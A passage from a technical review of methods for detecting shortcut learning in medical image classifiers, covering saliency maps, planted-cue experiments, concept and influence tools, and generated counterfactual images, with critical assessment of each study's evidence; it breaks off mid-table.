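Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had warned against this use of heatmaps in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argued that current methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. Suppose the map for a pneumonia result is bright over part of the lung. The network may have detected the cloudy area there, but it could also have responded to the border of the heart or to a texture that the scanner produced. The doctor has to guess, and will naturally assume that the network detected what a doctor would have seen. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended that developers test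 models thoroughly, and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

In line with this argument, Chapagai and colleagues found that false alarms usually came with maps as plausible as those for correct results. They also cite a randomised study in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. They didn't test how radiologists would use the heatmaps from their own study, so the randomised study is more direct evidence about doctors.

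DeGrave and colleagues take the opposite view on requirements, because an external test can miss some shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues make a related case about foundation models, where one flaw can spread to every classifier built on them.

Ghassemi and colleagues partly agree with DeGrave's team. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, and DeGrave's team wanted people to study many maps before a hospital adopts a model, not to trust one map at the bedside. The two groups still disagree about whether to make this compulsory. A developer could meet a loosely worded requirement by printing a few sensible heatmaps, which can be produced for almost any model. The requirement would have to specify examining many images and then testing any cue found, by editing the images or by a similar method.

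### Turning maps into a measurement

Achara and colleagues designed a tool called OSCAR to make such an examination depend less on a person's impressions. It compares three networks. The first is the disease classifier suspected of using a shortcut. The second predicts the attribute that might serve as that shortcut, such as the patient's sex. The third predicts the disease but was trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes.

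The researchers make a saliency map from each network for every test image. They divide each map into small regions, rank the regions from most to least important, and take each region's median rank over all the images. These medians give each network a single ranking, $R$, of the regions. If the suspect classifier uses signs of the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble the sex network's.

Two networks can also look at the same regions because those regions matter for the disease. To allow for this, the team uses linear regression to predict the first two rankings from that of the balanced network, and keeps only what is left over:

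$$e_{\text{suspect}} = R_{\text{suspect}} - \hat R_{\text{suspect}}(R_{\text{balanced}}), \qquad e_{\text{sex}} = R_{\text{sex}} - \hat R_{\text{sex}}(R_{\text{balanced}}).$$

The main result is the correlation between these two remainders. A value near 1 means that the suspect classifier differs from the balanced one in the direction of the sex network.

The team trained classifiers on 10,000 CheXpert chest X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs. They deliberately skewed the set to have 4,975 images of women with fluid, 4,975 of men without fluid, and only 25 each of women without fluid and men with fluid. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 for a classifier trained on a similarly skewed set of brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease.

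As the team replaced more of the chest X-rays with the rarer combinations, the correlation fell towards zero. A simple model could predict sex almost equally well from the features of the most skewed classifier (AUC 0.92) and the balanced one (AUC 0.91), but OSCAR distinguished the two, at least in this design.

OSCAR also maps the regions that contributed most to the correlation. On the chest X-rays these were spread widely, which Achara and colleagues tentatively connect with shadows from breast tissue. To test whether the regions matter, they reduced the regions' influence on the classifier's score and measured accuracy for the worst-served group, such as men with fluid. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, this raised one network's accuracy from 21% to 75%. On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with one network design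 and fell from 35% to 33% with the other. These results give little support for using the chest map to locate the shortcut. The team suggests that the useful regions are harder to separate from the others on chest X-rays because fluid doesn't always appear in the same place.

The correlation is also limited because it compares where two networks look, not what they detect there. A fluid detector and a sex detector could both concentrate on the lower chest for different reasons, and the balanced network may not remove all of that overlap. The significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM map have similar values, so the test underestimates how likely the maps are to agree by chance.

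An auditor also has to choose the attribute beforehand, have it recorded for the patients and train two extra networks. OSCAR can therefore test a suspicion about an attribute such as sex or age, but would not by itself reveal an unexpected cue. An auditor who suspected that a model was using the hospital as a shortcut could train the second network to recognise hospitals, and might then see one corner of the image stand out and find a marker there.

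## Experiments with planted shortcuts

An auditor might notice a bright corner on a saliency map and find a marker there, or might miss it. Documented cases can't show which is more likely because they include only shortcuts that somebody found, and nobody knows how many have been missed.

Experimenters plant a shortcut in the training data and check that the trained network relies on it. They can then measure how often a tool, or a person using it, finds the shortcut. They can also train a network without the shortcut and count false alarms.

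Experiments with planted shortcuts test different things depending on how much information about the shortcut the experimenters provide. Achara and colleagues, for example, supplied OSCAR with the attribute to check, which is an easier test than finding a cue that nobody has named.

### A tag on hand X-rays

Julius Adebayo, whose team had earlier made saliency maps of networks with random weights, then studied the harder case of a shortcut the user doesn't know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They ask whether an explanation tool would reveal this.

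The team trained networks to sort children into five stages of development using 12,282 hand X-rays, and to grade arthritis using 5,778 knee X-rays. They also used photographs of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, they gave the pre-puberty class one of three cues: a text tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They regarded the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as invisible.

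To check that a network relied on the cue, they took images that it did not classify as pre-puberty, added the cue and ran it again:

$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{pre-puberty with the cue} \mid \text{not pre-puberty without it}).$$

A network counted as dependent on a planted cue if it scored above 0.85, while a normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. The team therefore used a deliberate edit to confirm the shortcut before testing any explanation tool.

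The experiments tested three kinds of explanation. Saliency maps came from four methods, including Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the simple derivative map. Concept scores estimate how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence rankings list the training images that most affected the network's result on a given test image.

### Known and unknown cues

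For the saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of maps with a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" below highlights only the cue. These are the results for two of the four methods on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Tag, simple derivative | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, simple derivative | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
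|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network and ideal map, images with the cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Dependent and normal networks, images without the cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Dependent and normal networks, images with the cue | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The first row covers the case where someone already suspects the cue and examines images that contain it. The maps located the tag fairly well but not the blur.

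The second row covers an engineer who doesn't know the cue and sees only images without it. High similarity means that the dependent network's maps look like a normal network's, so they don't reveal the dependence. Guided Backpropagation maps had high similarity, but the simple derivative maps had a similarity of only 0.37 for the tag, which is weak on the team's own scale. The engineer still couldn't detect this difference without a normal network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

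This row represents the engineer's position fairly, but it is pessimistic for developers who have the training data, because a developer who opened twenty maps of pre-puberty training images would see a tag in all of them.

The maps also gave false positives. When the researchers gave tagged hand X-rays to a normal network, its simple derivative maps had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal map, close to the dependent network's 0.65. For the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal than the dependent network's (0.76 against 0.71). A bright patch over a marker is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, which is another reason not to treat Zech's heatmaps of side markers as confirmation.

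Concept scores produced fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for the planted shortcuts, the scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the researchers supplied only the parts of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would examine, the scores did not distinguish a network that relied on a shortcut from a normal one.

Influence rankings had the same limitation, because somebody first had to choose a tagged test image. For such an image, a dependent network's most influential training images included more tagged ones. A common check on these rankings is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. Dependent networks did better on this check, so a good result could wrongly reassure a developer.

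The team also tried a method that proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Two hundred people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

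| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Dependent network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Dependent network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the network that relied on the planted shortcut. The researchers conclude that none of the tools worked for people without a warning.

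That conclusion holds if success means rejecting the network. But among participants who received no warning, those who saw saliency maps or concept scores gave the shortcut-dependent network a median rating one point below the normal network's on a five-point scale, while those who saw no explanations gave both networks the same median rating. The tools may have made some participants suspicious without enabling them to identify the problem, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to support much more than that.

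It is also unclear how far the result applies to radiologists. They know what belongs in an X-ray, which might help them notice a strange stripe, but they also see hospital tags every day, so they might ignore one.

### Information that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contained more information than these results suggested. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 dependent networks and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

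With saliency maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% on another. On the second, it was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class that had not been associated with it. The researchers saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person could use.

This shows that a shortcut can leave traces in maps of unrelated images, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 140 networks, and the researchers already knew which of them relied on a shortcut. Those that did all relied on the same cue. An auditor usually has one network and doesn't know whether it relies on a shortcut. The shapes are also much simpler than X-rays.

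Cardozo and colleagues' criticism of the similarity scores is more immediately useful. They scored artificial maps of pure noise on detecting a known cue and got 0.965, compared with 1 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported scores close to zero for pairs of random images, so the scale evidently depends on how researchers prepare the maps. A score such as 0.65 therefore means little without a baseline from maps prepared in the same way.

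### Three cues in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert images and planted one of three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The cue appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the diseased images and in none of the healthy ones. They tested each classifier on images with the same proportions. The AUC rose to almost 1 as the share of diseased images with the cue increased, so a developer looking only at this internal test would have seen an improvement.

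The study compared six methods. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM use derivatives. SHAP and LIME both estimate how much each region of an image matters. Gifsplanation generates a counterfactual image. Attri-Net is itself a classifier, designed to base its decisions on maps that people can inspect.

The main measure was the share of the cue that appeared among the brightest 10% of a map's pixels:

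$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cue pixels in the brightest 10\%}}{\text{all cue pixels}}.$$

If a tag covers 1,000 pixels and 900 of them are in the brightest 10% of the map, the sensitivity is 0.9. A random map would score about 0.1. The researchers used only images whose classification changed when they added the cue, and they checked whether the map changed with it.

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was very good at locating the tag but had difficulty with the lines, probably because it divides the image into regions and a small tag fits inside one more easily than a long line does. In the examples with lines, only Attri-Net's maps highlighted the cue in a way people could easily interpret. The derivative-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation had similar sensitivity whether or not the training images had contained the cue, which fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that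 it was prone to false alarms.

The measure doesn't penalise a map for highlighting other areas. In an image of 100,000 pixels, a map's brightest 10% could include the whole 1,000-pixel tag and 9,000 equally bright pixels elsewhere, so a person might not notice the tag. This matters less for SHAP, which tended to highlight only the cue in the published examples.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify reliance on a spurious cue. Their experiment supports this for visible cues in images that contain them, if someone recognises what the map highlights. They did not test the maps on people, though they call such a test the ultimate assessment. Developers who want Attri-Net's explanations have to use it as their classifier, because it can't explain a network they already have.

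### Looking in the right place

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) came to doubt that a network with a shortcut will highlight the wrong part of the image in a saliency map. They had started with that assumption, as developers who check saliency maps usually do.

In their medical experiments, they created an artificial correlation between a disease and a real difference between X-rays, instead of planting an object in the images. To test detection of an enlarged heart, they combined PadChest and NIH images so that 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones came from the NIH. They reversed these proportions in the test set. For pneumonia, they did the same with the direction of the X-ray, front to back or back to front.

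The team then tried to make networks use the right region. For the heart, this was a circle that left out the edges of the image. For pneumonia, it was the boxes that experts had drawn around the diseased areas. GradMask penalises a network during training if its output is sensitive to pixels outside the region. ActDiff penalises it if its internal features change when those pixels are shuffled. The team also tried a simpler method, which was to train networks on images in which those pixels were already shuffled.

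Overlap measures how well a map matches the region. It is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives averages over ten networks, and its overlaps are for maps made with the Integrated Gradients method.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
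| Pixels outside already shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary, no planted correlation | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

In the heart task, ActDiff raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58, which was higher than that of the network trained without the planted correlation. But the AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73, far below the other network's 0.93, so a developer choosing between the two by their maps would have picked the worse one.

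The pneumonia results showed the opposite pattern. ActDiff improved AUC the most, from 0.20 to 0.68, although its overlap was the lowest in the table. This is weaker evidence, because even the network without the planted correlation had an overlap of only 0.10. If none of the maps locates pneumonia well, a difference between 0.02 and 0.08 means little.

A toy task provides a clearer example of a good network with a misleading map. Networks had to tell whether a picture contained one cross or two, and the position of a small box indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. Networks trained with everything except the crosses shuffled could not learn to link the box's position to the answer. They did well on the test, but their maps still highlighted the box.

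Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern inside the permitted region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. They also point out that a confounder can affect the region itself. A hospital's scanner, for example, changes the appearance of the heart as well as the edges of the image.

When averaged over 500 test images, the maps did highlight the shoulders more strongly in the heart networks trained with the planted correlation than in those trained without it. Someone studying these averages could have become suspicious of the shoulders. But they would have needed a second set of networks trained on balanced data to notice the difference, and a developer who could assemble such data would already have suspected the hospital. The researchers also caution that they used small datasets and very large shifts between training and testing.

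### Are planted cues realistic?

A planted tag is usually easy to detect because it has the same shape and position in every image, and it may appear in every image of one class. Natural cues vary more. Chest drains take different paths across the lung, and about a fifth of the NIH pneumothorax images don't show one. A tool that finds a planted tag might therefore miss a drain.

This objection weakens the successes more than the failures, because a tool that misses an obvious tag is unlikely to find a faint one. However, natural cues can be easier for people to interpret. A radiologist who sees a drain on a map knows what it means, whereas a blurred background has no medical meaning.

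Planting a cue also doesn't remove the shortcuts already in a dataset. Adebayo and colleagues' normal networks were free of the three planted cues but could have relied on other shortcuts. If a map highlighted one of those, the experimenters might mistake a correct warning for a false alarm.

Later benchmarks plant more varied cues. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds noise, a square in a fixed position, or a randomly placed square to skin photographs and chest X-rays, and varies how strongly each cue predicts the label. The experiments test ways to prevent shortcuts, but the same images could also be used to test ways to detect them.

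*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tests one detection method, ICON, on both planted and natural correlations. ICON takes a list of possible cues and estimates how much of the variation in a network's features each one explains after accounting for the others and for the diagnosis. When two cues could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one.

The team planted a microscope-lens artifact in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in ten training sets. Across these sets, the importance that ICON gave the artifact in the network's output, relative to everything else on the list, rose from about zero to 43%. They then tested the network trained without the artifact on images in which the artifact and melanoma were correlated (up to 0.94). ICON gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers, whereas a standard probe, which only measures whether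 the features can predict the cue, gave it up to 12%. ICON therefore better distinguished a cue that a network uses from one that is merely correlated with the disease in the test images.

The researchers next used brain scans without planted shortcuts. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON indicated that the network relied mainly on sex. When they retrained it on a subset in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. Training on fewer people could explain part of the fall, but the result is reasonable support for ICON's finding.

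Sex was one of the 30 variables that the researchers had supplied. ICON can't identify a cue that isn't on that list, but it measures how much of the variation in a network's output the listed variables leave unexplained. For a network that estimated age from brain scans, this was about 22%. A missing cue could explain the remainder, but so could a listed cue that the network represents in a way ICON's linear method can't capture.

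*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also moves from synthetic data to real images. One experiment used a general-purpose model that handles both text and images to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the highest-ranked concepts was "wiring", and the X-rays that activated it most strongly showed pacemaker wires and ECG leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, but whether it is one depends on whether "abnormal" includes medical devices, as with the metal hardware in MURA. Researchers using slice discovery had already identified ECG wires as a cue.

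Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, study planted and natural cues side by side in four medical datasets: skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and ECG recordings. Their tools pick out images or internal features for which a network behaves unusually, and developers and medical experts then decide whether a shortcut is responsible. Once they have a few examples of a cue, they calculate a direction $h$ in the network's feature space that represents it. Every other image gets the score

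$$s = h^{\top}a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is its feature vector. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and recalculate the direction, which saves them from searching the whole collection.

The researchers report identifying both planted and natural cues this way. But the natural ones include plasters, rulers and pacemakers, which people working on medical shortcuts already know to look for. A harder test would be to plant a realistic but unfamiliar cue in some networks and give these, along with networks without the cue, to experts who don't know which are which.

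## Generated counterfactual images

A saliency map can highlight the skin around a mole, but a counterfactual image might show which feature of that skin affects the model's diagnosis. If a generated version of the photograph has pinker skin and gets a different diagnosis, a dermatologist can test whether skin color influences the model.

### How a counterfactual image is made

Joseph Paul Cohen, who also led the study of labels in different X-ray collections, and colleagues (2021) describe one of the simplest methods in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress X-rays and rebuild them. The encoder $E$ turns an X-ray $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns the list back into an X-ray. To raise a classifier's score $f$ for a disease, they shift the list in the direction that raises the score fastest,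 then decode it:

$$x_\lambda = D\!\left(z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}\right).$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a stronger change, and a negative $\lambda$ lowers the score. The heart might grow in an animation of the images as the score for an enlarged heart rises.

The decoder was trained only on X-rays, so its output should look roughly like one. Without this constraint, the easiest way to change the score is usually an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny pixel changes. In his doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) notes that such patterns can strongly affect a classifier even though people can't see them.

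For example, suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 90,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.002 and lowering the others by 0.002 adds 90,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 9 to the score. If the score is the log odds of disease, the odds rise about 8,000-fold, although the two images look identical. This shows that the classifier is fragile, but it doesn't suggest a cue a doctor could recognise.

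Researchers can also edit an image without using the classifier to guide the changes. They name an attribute, such as fluid around the lungs, have a generator add it, and then run the classifier on the result. This tests a cue that somebody already suspects, as experimenters did when they added ink and scale bars to skin images. Edits guided by the classifier can suggest a cue that nobody had considered.

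### Five skin classifiers

In the COVID-19 audit, the generator had no access to the classifiers. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later used images generated with guidance from the classifiers to study five skin cancer models in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a 2023 preprint. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

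Two of the classifiers came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. ModelDerm was an academic model, and a later version was approved for use in Europe. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic network using the original training data. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller imitation of the winning model from a 2020 competition.

The team tested how well each classifier distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them. None did so satisfactorily on 282 images that had not been public when the team obtained the classifiers. The poor results were a reason for suspicion, but they didn't point to a particular cue because the images included rare diseases and many skin tones.

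To look for cues, the team adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. It divides the classifier's possible scores into ten bins and trains a generator $G$ to alter a photograph $x$ so that its score falls in a chosen bin $c$. The training has three goals:

- The classifier's score for $G(x,c)$ should be close to the middle of bin $c$.
- A second network, the discriminator, should be unable to distinguish the altered photographs from real ones.
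- Moving an altered photograph back to its original bin should approximately recover the original, so $G(G(x,c'),c) \approx x$ when $x$ started in bin $c$.

The third goal is to keep the photograph recognisable, as in CycleGAN. The published method gave this goal 100 times the weight of each of the others. DeGrave and colleagues gradually lowered the multiple to 3 so that the alterations would be large enough to see. The amount of change in a counterfactual image therefore depends partly on the experimenters' choice.

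For each classifier, they trained one generator on 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC and another on 889 ordinary clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics processor.

The generators then altered 192 photographs for each classifier, making one version of each photograph that was classified as benign and one that was classified as malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The team turned these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

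Comparing two generated images is safer than comparing a generated image with a real one. If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both images will be blurred, and the dermatologists won't mistake the blur for a cue.

The table lists some of the attributes they identified.

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Already known? | Tested by a separate edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes, dermatologists use it too | No |
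| Darker skin around the lesion | More malignant in clinical photographs | Classifiers were known to do worse on dark skin, but not why | No |
| Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images | Yes, as an artifact in the images | No |
| More textured skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Reported as new | No |
| Pinker image | Depends on the classifier | Reported as new | Yes |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, so the classifiers were not simply ignoring the disease. Some other attributes may carry indirect medical information. Hair and skin texture can indicate where on the body a lesion is, and texture can also reflect a patient's age or sun exposure. Pinkness is harder to justify medically because it often changed across the whole photograph, as it would with different lighting or camera settings.

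Pinkness was the only attribute that DeGrave and colleagues checked directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula instead of a generator, then ran the classifiers again. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as the counterfactual images had indicated. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

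This is good evidence that counterfactual images can suggest a cue nobody had specified, and that the classifiers depended on that cue. The same team ran both experiments, so this is not an independent replication, but the colour shift does not rely on the generator being accurate. The researchers suspect that the classifiers learned to use tint because people took or processed the training photographs in different ways. They did not test whether tint predicted the diagnosis in those photographs, so tint may not be a shortcut in the full sense.

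The team knew of no reliable way to change most of the other attributes individually. These attributes were therefore likely cues, based on the generated images, but no separate experiment confirmed them.

### Features that change together

Features that occur together in a generator's training images may also change together in its output, even though the classifier may have responded to only one of them. When the dermatologists saw darker skin in a malignant version, for example, they couldn't tell whether the generator had changed the patient's skin tone or the lighting. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that either possibility is worrying.

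The original version of their method made the problem worse because its discriminator compared each altered photograph with real photographs that had similar scores. If the photographs that a classifier scored as benign happened to show more hair, the generator would have to add hair to its benign versions for them to pass as real, even if the classifier ignored hair. A dermatologist would then wrongly report that the classifier used hair as a cue.

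DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by having the discriminator compare altered photographs with all real ones, whatever their scores. Attributes that don't matter to the classifier can still differ between the two versions of a photograph, though they argue that this change rules that out. If nearly all the pale lesions in a collection are on hairy skin, the new discriminator will also rate a pale lesion on hairless skin as unrealistic. The generator may then add hair whenever it lightens a lesion, even if the classifier responds only to the lesion.

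They also retrained some generators from scratch and found that the same attributes changed. This makes it less likely that a cue was an accident of one training run. However, attributes could still change together because they occur together in the collection, since the new generators learned from the same photographs.

The method can miss cues as well. DeGrave and colleagues say that it gives little information about features that rarely appear in the images they examined, such as patches. The dermatologists could report only what they noticed, and a subtle change might greatly affect the score yet be absent from their notes. How often they mentioned an attribute therefore does not measure how much it affected the score.

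### Expert panels and eye makeup

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and colleagues (2024) try to separate the attributes. An algorithm searches the many internal settings of their generator, StylEx, for those that most affect the classifier. The researchers then raise or lower each of these settings separately and show the resulting images to a panel of experts from several disciplines. They apply this method to eight prediction tasks using photographs of the retina, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

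Many of the attributes were familiar medical signs, such as types of cataract or an enlarged heart. Others were possible shortcuts. Underexposed chest X-rays were associated with a prediction of "abnormal", and eye makeup with a prediction of low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. On average, women have lower levels than men and are more likely to wear makeup, which could explain the link.

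Makeup is the best example here of an unexpected cue, because a list of scanner settings and medical devices would leave it out. The panel was useful because someone had to recognise the generator's changes to the eyelids as makeup and think about who wears it.

The researchers also report differences between men's and women's retinas that were new to the medical literature. Networks could already predict sex from retinal photographs, which is difficult for doctors. According to DeGrave's dissertation, an earlier study that measured features chosen by people had explained only part of that ability.

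Lang and colleagues present their interpretations as hypotheses for further research. Changing one setting at a time narrows the possible causes, but a single setting can still alter several things in an image. Researchers could easily test the makeup hypothesis by photographing the same people with and without makeup, as Winkler and colleagues did with ink on skin.

### A test with radiologists

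Cohen and colleagues tested whether their animations helped doctors judge individual predictions. Two radiologists assessed 240 positive predictions from chest X-ray classifiers, half of which were false alarms. They saw either the animations or traditional saliency maps and rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale.

Doctors were 0.15 points more confident in correct predictions with the animations than with the maps (p = 0.01). They were also 0.04 points more confident in false alarms, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.57). The larger increase for correct predictions is encouraging, though small. Doctors did not become less confident in the false alarms, which they would need to do to catch errors.

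Like Chapagai and colleagues' test of heatmaps, the study was about judging individual predictions, so it doesn't measure how well radiologists find shortcuts.

### Adding a disease to an X-ray

*RoentMod* uses edited images to test whether models that report several diseases at once treat one disease as a sign of another. The researchers suspected this because very ill patients often have several diseases. If they were right, adding fluid around the lungs to an X-ray would also raise a model's score for another disease, such as a hernia.

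The tool adds random noise to a real X-ray, then removes the noise while following a text prompt such as "edema". Adding less noise preserves more of the patient's anatomy. The researchers built the tool by combining RoentGen, which generates synthetic X-rays, with a public image editor, and neither needed further training.

The researchers first tested the editing tool on 100 MIMIC-CXR images with no recorded disease, adding each of eight findings separately to make 800 images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read half, and together they judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they appeared in only 76% and 70%. The readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, which the researchers admit could have made the results look better.

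The team then tested two models from the public TorchXRayVision library and two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+. For each X-ray, they recorded how many percentile points an edit moved a model's score, relative to that model's scores for the whole collection. If adding a lung mass moves the pneumonia score from the 40th percentile to the 70th, the change is 30 points.

In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for others. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every finding by 20 to 58 points. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. Scores changed less in the TorchXRayVision model trained only on NIH images than in the one trained on several collections.

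Some of these reactions may have been correct, because the tool often added findings the team hadn't requested. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to show edema, and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show any other finding. A model should report an enlarged heart in those images. The team reported median changes, which reduces this problem when an extra finding appears in fewer than half of the images, because the median should then mostly reflect images without it. But this doesn't help with edema, which nearly always came with an enlarged heart.

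The results for edema are also hard to interpret. Both foundation models gave much higher edema scores after almost any edit. The models may treat every disease as a sign of edema, or the tool may leave a faint haze on all the X-rays it alters. The researchers acknowledge that their edits could include changes too subtle for people to see. A useful control would be to edit the same X-rays with a prompt for a normal chest. If the edema scores still rose, the added diseases could not be the cause.

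The team also trained a model on real NIH images and edited ones. Its predictions were much less affected by unrelated findings. On PadChest, it had a higher AUC than the TorchXRayVision model trained on NIH images alone for five of the six findings, with the largest gain for hernia (0.91 against 0.80). This is consistent with the ordinary model relying on shortcuts. However, RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the synthetic images also gave the new model information from a second hospital, which could explain some of the improvement.

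### Ten levels of bias

Nobody knew how much the four models in the *RoentMod* study relied on shortcuts, so the results could not be checked against a known answer. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) created a shortcut at ten strengths by selecting NIH images so that fluid around the lungs was increasingly associated with X-rays taken from back to front. At the weakest strength, fluid was present in 17.9% of these X-rays and 9.9% of those taken from front to back. At the strongest, the rates were 81.0% and 0.6%.

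The researchers trained classifiers to detect fluid at each level. Their image generator, RadCF, then produced a version of each test X-ray that looked as if it had been taken from the other direction. A classifier that relies only on the fluid should make the same prediction for both images.

The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. As a control, the researchers flipped the original images, shifted them slightly or altered their brightness and contrast. These edits did not change a larger share of predictions as the bias increased, so the biased classifiers were not just more sensitive to edits in general.

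RadCF also makes unwanted changes. When it reversed the direction of an X-ray, an automated check found that the presence or absence of fluid stayed the same in only about 73% of cases. The check makes mistakes, so the true figure may be higher, but some of the changed predictions were probably correct responses to fluid that RadCF had added or removed. These errors can't easily explain the rise from 11% to 47%, because RadCF edited the images for all ten levels.

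Xing and colleagues conclude that counterfactual images can reveal a shortcut that ordinary accuracy measures miss when the test set has the same bias as the training set. Their AUCs don't quite demonstrate this, because their test images were probably less biased than their training images. At the highest level of bias, a model that recognised only the direction would have an AUC of 0.96 on images with the training set's proportions. A classifier that relied heavily on direction should have come close to that, but the AUC on real images fell as the bias increased. If the test images had been equally biased, the AUC would probably have risen, and the shortcut would have been harder to notice.

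In a second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the shortcut by adding X-rays with reversed directions to the training set. These are the results for three levels of bias:

| Bias level | AUC from direction alone | AUC, ordinary training | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Predictions changed, edited images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
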